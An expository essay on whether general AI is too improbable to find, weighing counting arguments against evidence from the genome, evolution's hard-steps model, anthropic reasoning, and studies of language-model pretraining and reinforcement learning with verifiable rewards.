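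That ratio leaves out the large software library the script uses, and the operating system and chip the library needs. Baez describes a similar case, in which a program of less than four kilobytes generates an animated film of an alien landscape on a Windows computer. His programmer friend says a fair count would include part of the operating system, the graphics drivers and the hardware, but that this would add much less than one might think if somebody rewrote it all to be as short as possible. The same seems to be true of training. Karpathy's later llm.c trains GPT-2 in about 1,000 lines of C without the usual library.

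The training data are a larger omission. The GPT-2 reproduction learns from around nine billion tokens of web text written by people, which Dembski and Marks would rightly count as outside information. The script also contains the results of decades of research, such as which arrangement of neurons to use and how large each change to the weights should be. Its length therefore doesn't measure how much work it took to find. The people who make four-kilobyte films also needed decades to develop their techniques.

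A short learner doesn't rescue blind search either. Random typing would produce a particular string of 200,000 bits with a probability of about 10^-60,000, and even if somebody could shorten the script to a single kilobyte, the chance would be around 10^-2,500. The short learner helps because people do not search blindly. They reuse code that works, change a line, and see whether the error falls. So the premise that matters is whether partly successful learners give useful signals, and a script that trains a poor model usually does. (The smallest GPT-2 is itself far from generally capable, so the comparison shows only that a short program can produce a much longer one that is useful.)

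### The genome as a rough upper limit

Humans also start from fairly short instructions. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it takes two bits, and the whole genome takes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. An adult brain has something like 10^14 connections between neurons. Even at one bit per connection, listing them would take about 16,000 times as much space as the genome, so the genome must mostly contain rules for growing a brain that then learns. On this argument, the inherited part of a generally capable learner is less than 800 megabytes.

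The true figure may be much lower. Comparisons between mammals suggest that natural selection preserves only about 8% of the human genome, or about 60 megabytes. Most of that presumably has more to do with building and running a body than with intelligence.

Critics can object that a genome does nothing without an egg cell already full of working machinery, a womb, and the laws of chemistry, which fold proteins without further instructions. The genome is like a program that relies on a language's built-in functions, some of which an engineer may have to write herself. This is a serious objection to the exact number. But yeast and oak trees use much the same cellular machinery, so that machinery is unlikely to contain much that is specific to intelligence.

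Upbringing is harder to discount, because a child who grew up without language or other people would not acquire most of what we count as general capability. The genome therefore limits the size of the learner, but not how much the learner needs from its surroundings.

The limit also doesn't show how hard such a learner is to find. Sixty megabytes is about 500 million bits. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived on Earth. If each creature were a blind trial, evolution could have overcome odds of at most about 1 in 10^40, or 133 bits of improbability. Baum concluded that evolution cannot have searched the possible genomes by brute force.

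### What evolution's success tells us

Evolution nevertheless produced general intelligence without foresight. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, we can probably do it too before long.

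Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments from evolution. The first is that if a blind process produced human intelligence, the problem can't be extremely difficult, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second is that engineers could repeat what evolution did by running variation and selection on fast enough computers. Both arguments need the premise that human intelligence was not exceedingly hard for evolution to produce, and we cannot simply infer this from the fact that it evolved.

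Everybody who asks how rarely intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. This would be true if a smooth path of small improvements led from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produced intelligence. It would also be true if workable designs were rare and isolated, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produced intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. A defender of the counting argument can therefore explain our existence as luck, although the universe would have to contain vastly more planets than we can see for such luck to be likely anywhere.

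Whether our existence is still evidence depends on how we should reason from it, which is unsettled. Shulman and Bostrom use a story to explain the two leading rules. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. You know this and then find that your room number is ten or lower.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some reference class of observers, such as all the people God created. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers.

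| Rule | Before you see your number | After you see that it is ten or lower |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Heads and tails are equally likely | Heads is 100 times as likely |
| SIA | Tails is 100 times as likely | Heads and tails are equally likely |

If the reference class contains only intelligent beings that evolved, SSA makes the fact that we evolved useless as evidence, because every member of the class would observe the same thing whether intelligence evolves often or rarely. Other facts remain useful, such as the evolution of echolocation, which intelligence does not require. If we thought it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours, finding it on Earth would make the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

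SIA gives a very different result. If intelligence is easy, there are 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so SIA multiplies the odds that it is easy by the same factor. Even if all our other evidence made the hard hypothesis a trillion trillion times as likely as the easy one, SIA would still favour the easy one. The effect weakens if intelligence is too easy, because it would then usually appear earlier in a planet's life than it did on ours, or aliens would have settled the Earth before us. SIA therefore favours explanations of the empty sky in which civilisations arise but don't spread.

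A conclusion this strong from so little observation is suspicious. Shulman and Bostrom note that anyone who accepts SIA and gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that such a world exists. A commenter on *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, the LessWrong post announcing their paper, blames this result on careless use of infinity rather than on SIA. That may be right, but an argument for general AI that works only under SIA will not persuade anyone who doubts SIA.

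### What octopuses and crows add

SSA requires that intelligence evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that anything like it evolved elsewhere, so independent cases are evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have good memories and use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, can bend wire into hooks. Elephants also use tools and have some sense of number.

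This counts against the idea that memory, complex learning and tool use are hard to evolve from a simple nervous system. But evolving human-level intelligence could still have required luck at another stage. In slides on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Shulman lists the remaining options: human-level intelligence may be relatively easy to evolve, the step from crow or chimpanzee to human may be hard, or the common ancestor may have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend.

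Eyes illustrate the last possibility. They developed separately in many groups of animals, but all of them use a family of light-sensitive proteins that their common ancestor already had. Octopuses and humans may likewise have inherited, from their own common ancestor, some obscure advantage that was extremely unlikely to arise. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once. Even if that took a lucky accident, it need not prevent an engineer from building general AI, because she can study existing neurons, and models of single neurons already predict their behaviour quite well.

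The absence of a second human-like species is only weak evidence that the last step was hard. Humans already fill the niche of dominant tool-user, and all other hominins are extinct, so the first species to get that far might always end up being the only one, even if the last step were easy.

### The hard-steps model

The time intelligence took to appear on Earth is also evidence of how hard it is to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that it took about half of the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime. The typical time for intelligence to evolve has no obvious connection to how long stars burn, so it would be a coincidence if the two were close. If intelligence typically evolved in far less time than a star's lifetime, Carter argued, we should find ourselves on a younger planet. He concluded that it typically takes far longer, and that on nearly all planets the star burns out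 before intelligence evolves.

On his account, evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a step as hard if it is "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose there are n such steps, which must happen in order, and each has a small constant chance of happening per year. The chance of completing them all by time t is then roughly c × t^n, where c depends on how hard the steps are. If we look only at planets that succeed before their time T runs out, the share that have finished by time t is

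(t/T)^n.

Because the constant c cancels, the dates are some evidence of how many hard steps there were, but hardly any evidence of how hard they were. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example by the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to open five locks by trial and error and we hear only about those who succeed. The easy locks take a few minutes or less. The hard ones all take about the same time, usually 0.2 or 0.3 hours, even if one of them would normally take a million years.

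Climate models now suggest the Earth will stay habitable for only about another billion years. If intelligence took 4.5 billion years to evolve here (t) and the habitable period lasts 5.6 billion in total (T), then among planets that complete every hard step in time, the share that finish as early as ours is 80% for one hard step, 33% for five, 22% for seven and about 1% for twenty. For a hundred steps it is around three in ten billion. So we can rule out that luck sped up evolution at hundreds of points.

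The luck in our evolution is also unlikely to be concentrated in our recent past. If there were seven hard steps and the last one produced us, the chance that another fell within the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees is under 1%. Shulman and Bostrom take this as mild encouragement for AI. However, the result still allows for one step in that period, however difficult. The model also doesn't account for dead ends, such as an early type of nervous system that usually spreads everywhere and prevents a better one from evolving.

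Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The average gap between these is 0.84 billion years, close to the roughly 0.93 billion years the model predicts for five hard steps in 5.6 billion years. But the main reason for calling these steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once.

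Other explanations are possible. Later cases may have died out and left no trace. For a long time, biologists thought complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organelle for photosynthesis. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same some 100 million years ago. It has three known photosynthetic species, while the older event led to more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably never have known. Alternatively, the first success may have taken up the available room, or changed the environment so much that no other lineage could repeat it.

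Carter had rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily because he could think of no reason why it would then have taken so long. Mills and colleagues answer that we appeared late because the Earth became habitable for us late. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much only for the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the Earth's history. Complex cells and animals need much less, but the atmosphere probably lacked even that for the first half of the Earth's history.

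If Mills and colleagues are right, the time evolution took makes the search look much harder than it is, since engineers don't have to wait for the atmosphere to change. But the rise of oxygen only removed an obstacle, which doesn't show that animals or intelligence were likely to follow. It also can't explain the timing of the first two candidate hard steps, which came before it. Mills and colleagues admit that if the rise of oxygen was itself a fluke, there would still be hard steps, but geological ones, and they do not claim to have refuted the model. They suggest looking for signs of oxygen in the atmospheres of other planets, which should be common if their account is correct and rare if one of the early steps was hard.

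### How much computation evolution used

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. They start from 10^19 living insects with about 10^5 neurons each, and add a factor of ten for all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations a second with a very simple model, and ten million times as many with a very detailed one. They estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. (The figures they list suggest about 10^34 at the low end.) The fastest computer at the time could perform 10^16.

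Engineers could avoid much of this work. Most natural selection is for traits like parasite resistance, and mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say it is unclear whether avoiding such waste would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. But they leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which evolution did not have to simulate. And if intelligence on Earth was a fluke, reproducing it reliably might require simulating a vast number of planets.

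In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the world. She assumed that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment together performed about 10^25 operations a second, mostly in animals as small as worms, and that this went on for about a billion years, for a total of around 10^41 operations. This was the highest of her several estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative system, and she gave it a weight of only 10%. Another estimate, also weighted at 10%, assumed a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

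Her estimate has the same gaps as Shulman and Bostrom's. It counts neurons but not their surroundings, and it assumes that one Earth's worth of evolution would be enough. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that engineers would not use computation the way evolution did, and that evolution's total is therefore very weak evidence of how much they would need. If Mills and colleagues are right, a lack of oxygen also delayed evolution for part of the billion years, and the computation done in that time was not needed for the search.

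The research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, a large language model released in July 2025. Cotra's figure for evolution's total computation is 200 trillion times as large. Even a training run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's would fall short by a factor of two trillion, so nobody can expect to repeat evolution by brute force soon. Repeating it may be unnecessary if gradient descent on human data is much better than mutation and selection, but Cotra's figure doesn't show how much better it is.

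## What trained language models show

We can measure how much gradient descent on human writing improves on a blind draw at producing coherent text. Like the typist, a language model writes step by step. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Before training, it gives every token about the same probability, as the typist hits all her keys about equally often, and its output is noise. Gyges regards such an untrained network as the nearest thing in modern AI to drawing a mind at random.

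### Why an improbable passage can be coherent

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the untrained model spreads its guesses evenly. Each token then has an improbability of log2 50,000, or 15.6 bits. A given passage of 100 tokens, which is about 75 words, comes to 1,561 bits, a chance of about 10^-470. Now suppose that after training the model needs 2.6 bits per token on text it has not seen. The same passage comes to 260 bits, a chance of about 10^-78. (The 2.6 is only an illustration. A rate of 2.56 nats per token, like the one measured in *Semantic Chunking*, is 3.7 bits and gives about 10^-111.)

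Even the trained model would need around 10^78 attempts to produce that particular passage, which is more than any machine could make, but nobody needs that particular passage. At 2.6 bits per token, there are about 2^260, or 10^78, typical passages, each with a chance of around 10^-78, so together they have nearly all of the probability. Similarly, any given order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 10^-68, yet every shuffle produces some order. The untrained model could also write these 10^78 passages, but its chance of producing one of them, whichever it is, is about 10^-392.

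A low bits-per-token figure on human text does not quite prove that the model's own text is coherent. A model that wrote like a person once in a million attempts and produced gibberish otherwise would need only about 20 more bits to encode a human passage than a model that always wrote like a person, or 0.2 bits per token over 100 tokens. So we also have to read what models write, and current models produce fluent prose on practically every attempt. Hardly any search remains when a trained model writes, because the search took place during training.

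### How gradient descent supplies the difference

In training, the model reads human text and predicts each token from the ones before it. If it gave the actual next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −log p. Before they become probabilities, the model's guesses are scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of token i is

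p_i − y_i,

where y_i is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others. For the untrained model, this is −0.99998 for the right token and +0.00002 for each of the other 49,999. Training should therefore raise the first score a lot and lower the others very slightly.

The scores depend on the weights, so the chain rule, applied backwards through the network one layer at a time, gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight w. Gradient descent then changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

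w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Working out all the derivatives takes only a few times as much computation as making the prediction, however many weights there are. Testing the weights one by one would take at least one prediction for each, or 124 million for the smallest GPT-2. Dawkins's weasel program, by comparison, learned only how many letters of a phrase were right.

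A blind search gains only one bit of information each time it doubles its number of trials. In training, a model that starts by giving every possible token equal probability can gain up to 15.6 bits from each token. The nine billion tokens in the GPT-2 reproduction could therefore supply up to 140 billion bits, far more than the roughly two billion bits that the weights take up. Most of this information repeats what the model has already learned, but the upper limit grows in proportion to the amount of text.

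Partial knowledge of text also helps, just as the typist did better once she used letter or word frequencies. A network can lower its loss by learning which tokens are common, and then which tokens tend to follow others, long before it can keep to a topic.

The odd-or-even problem with a secret set of positions is an exception, because someone who knows all but one of the positions still predicts no better than chance. When the set is large, gradient descent therefore gets almost no information about which positions matter, although other methods solve the problem easily.

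### What comes from human text

All of this depends on the training text, which is outside information in Dembski and Marks's sense. The same network trained on uniformly random tokens could not get below 15.6 bits per token on new ones. The 13-bit improvement with real text comes from regularities in what people write and a network design that can pick them up.

Gyges accepts this dependence and uses it to argue against treating AI systems as random draws. What we train systems to do generally comes from human data and human concerns, and every method that currently works needs a lot of data. He argues that building something intelligent that had learned little about people would require excluding all of language, for a start. He allows a few exceptions, such as pure mathematics and perhaps some training in which systems compete with each other.

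Learning from text is a limitation when we want something nobody has written, such as the proof of an open conjecture. A model can get around this by proposing answers and learning from a program that checks them. The number of possible answers matters again here, because a model that never proposes a correct one may learn nothing from the checker.

### Many attempts at one problem

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its first success takes 1/p attempts on average. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for the typing monkeys. In *Large Language Monkeys*, named after the infinite monkey theorem, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how the share of solved problems grows with the number of attempts. They point out that any model that gives every sequence a nonzero probability would solve every problem given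 unlimited attempts, so the question is what it can solve in a feasible number.

| Model | Problems | Solved in one attempt | Solved in many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (real software bugs) | 15.9% | 56% in 250 |
| Pythia-160M | MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.27% | 57% in 10,000 |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (programming competitions) | 0.02% | 7.1% in 10,000 |
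| All eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% in 10,000 |

These models are old and weak by present standards, but their results show how unevenly the chance of success is spread across problems. If Gemma-2B had its average 0.02% chance on every programming problem, 10,000 attempts at each would have solved 86% of them. It solved only 7.1%, so its chance on most problems must have been far below that average. The Pythia models solved no problems even with 10,000 attempts at each, which Brown and colleagues tentatively attribute to how little code those models had seen.

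Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the attempts. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts, and to 98.44% in 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues picked an answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score solutions, the best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range. Some of the correct answers are probably lucky guesses, because the test checks only the final answer. Correct programs are harder to guess, but the tests used to check them are sometimes wrong. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the supplied tests rejected a solution that the collection lists as correct.

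### When every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards turns such attempts into training. The model tries each problem several times, a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and an update to the weights makes the successful attempts more likely. A widely used version, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

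If one of eight attempts passes, the average reward is 0.125, and the success gets an advantage of about +2.65 while each failure gets about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are all zero and the problem has no effect on the weights. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four methods that learn nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of passing, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no success.

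Text provides far more information to learn from than pass-or-fail results do. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit, and if the chance of success is one in a million, an attempt provides about 0.00002 bits on average.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that got stuck in this way. A model with 14 billion weights was learning to fix real software bugs, and its engineers had made the run stable. But only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and the reward came only at the end of each attempt, so it did not show which of about ten commands had mattered. The average reward stayed flat, at 0.196 after 16 steps and 0.181 after 146, and the model gained no new ability to fix bugs.

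Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a general limit for a simplified kind of model. Let C be the largest ratio between the probability that the best achievable model gives to an answer and the probability that the base model gives to it, where the base model is the one that reinforcement learning starts from. No method in their framework can guarantee a nearly optimal result with fewer draws than about

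min{C, exp(R/β)},

where R is the highest possible reward and β sets the penalty for moving away from the base model. If the best model would write a certain proof half the time and the base model does so once in 10^12 attempts, C is at least 5 × 10^11. With a weak penalty, the learner then has to draw about that many answers.

This is the counting argument with the base model's probabilities in place of a uniform distribution, and it can be answered in the same way. Under further assumptions, Foster and colleagues show that a learner that can explore one token at a time depends on the base model's probability of producing each good token, rather than its probability of producing the whole answer. If an answer has 100 tokens and the base model gives each right one a chance of 1 in 10, the ratio falls from about 10^100 to about 10.

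### Whether such training goes beyond the base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning of this kind mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already find. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised success on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

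Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this result. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the problems. They also found that learning from a stronger model's written solutions did extend what a model could solve, which fits their account, since those solutions contain information the base model lacks.

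Newer work on small models partly agrees. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The earlier version solved all 29 within 64 attempts each. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) report that the first-attempt success rate of a model with a billion weights rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with training. They conclude that the knowledge was already in the model before training. But the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues usually saw that share fall.

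The disagreement is over 8 bits of improbability, the amount made up by raising a 1 in 256 chance to near-certainty. In the illustration above, pretraining made up for 1,300 bits over a passage of 100 tokens. Even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right, the number of possible answers is no reason to expect failure on these problems, because after pretraining the model could already find the answers within a few hundred attempts.

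Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the usual interpretation of the decline in success over many attempts. If a model has a 1 in 8 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 256 attempts will all fail only about once in 10^15 times, so further training on that problem cannot noticeably raise the share solved within 256 attempts. It can still make the model's answers less varied, which lowers success on other problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, first-attempt success on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost more problems than it gained.

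Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and success within 256 attempts rose above the base model's on both hard benchmarks. They gave each failure a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average, so training made the failed attempts less likely. Some methods can therefore get a training signal from unsolved problems. The signal is weak because each failure only pushes the model away from one wrong answer out of very many, though it may help with other attempts that make the same mistake. With a refined version of this method, the share of problems solved on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of only 30.

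### How a model reaches problems it never solved

A model may fail to solve a long problem only because it has to get every step right. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a five-step problem. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3^5), and 128 attempts will probably all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 17% of the time.

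The experiments used invented kinds of algebra, such as adding numbers written in a secret alphabet. The models trained only on single operations and then had to solve problems with two to five. Of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models could solve 22.6% reliably, with an average success rate of 60%. Some of the models also got worse at single operations they had already mastered. Whether this counts as a new ability or a sharper version of old ones, the models never had to find a five-step solution by luck before they could start learning.

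In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found that training can also produce shorter methods. Their model had learned to rewrite strings one rule at a time, for example by replacing "ae" with "c" and then "bc" with "a". Solving the harder problems this way took more steps than the limit on answer length allowed. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. The researchers then trained it with pass-or-fail rewards on a mixture in which 60% of the problems were short enough to solve one rule at a time. The model began to combine steps, replacing "bae" directly with "a", and could then solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

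The researchers knew every rule of their system, so they could check that the shortcuts were valid. They also compared GRPO with imitating successful attempts, which improved faster at first but then stalled. Imitation copies everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also lowers the probability of steps that are more common in failures than in successes.

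Partial credit is a third way to train a model on problems it never solves. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles based on an old computer game, Manufactoria, rewritten in a made-up programming language so that no model could have seen a solution. A model with four billion weights failed every problem in one family of puzzles in 128 attempts, and training with pass-or-fail rewards did not help. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but fewer than one program in 10,000 passed all the tests. When they switched back to pass-or-fail rewards, the success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

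These studies all used small models and problems that a computer can check, and most of the clearest cases are artificial. They support the view that the result depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. When no easier versions, separate steps or partial credit connect a task to what the model can do, the model again needs about 1/p attempts.

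### What could count against the decoy claim

Success on one family of puzzles falls far short of general capability. Sun and colleagues also trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models handled harder versions of these problems and combinations of skills they had been trained on separately, though less well as the problems got more complex. They mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting position from which the ball repeats its path forever.

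In the same study, GPT-5 was the only model tested in September 2025 that had any real success on the medium level of the Manufactoria puzzles, and no model solved the hard level. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores do not describe what the best systems can do now. The test's design is still useful, because it is hard to solve new puzzles in a new language from memory. Scores also depend on details that have little to do with ability. Chen and colleagues found that their base model did better on every benchmark when they accepted a correct answer anywhere in its response.

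Van Rooij and colleagues would presumably call all such systems decoys, which seem human-like until somebody tests them rigorously. If a system passed a rigorous test, some part of their argument would have to be wrong. Guerzhoy lists three possible explanations for a machine learning a task that the proof, if sound, would make intractable: the formal definition does not capture what we mean by intractable, the proof is flawed, or the machine succeeded despite the intractability. The third might be conceivable for recognising photographs, but he notes that the same proof would also cover sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is plainly easy to learn.

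The decoy claim is testable only if its defenders say in advance which result would change their minds. The phrase "rigorous and unbiased" does not specify what counts as passing. A fair test might draw new situations at random from ordinary work and conversation, give the same ones to people, and have judges compare the responses without knowing which came from a machine. Both sides would agree beforehand on how large a difference matters and whether the machine has to make the same kinds of mistakes as people. A pass would be hard to reconcile with the claim that anything built in a few months must be a decoy, though it would not prove that the machine can do everything a person can.

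Some people who doubt current methods give reasons other than the number of possibilities. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that machines need to learn to predict the effects of actions. He has also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course for good, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right about once in 23,000 attempts. Although this resembles a counting argument, the result depends on e, which researchers can measure for a particular model and training can reduce. If e were 0.01%, the same answer would be right 90% of the time. The assumption that errors are final also fails when a model corrects its own mistakes.
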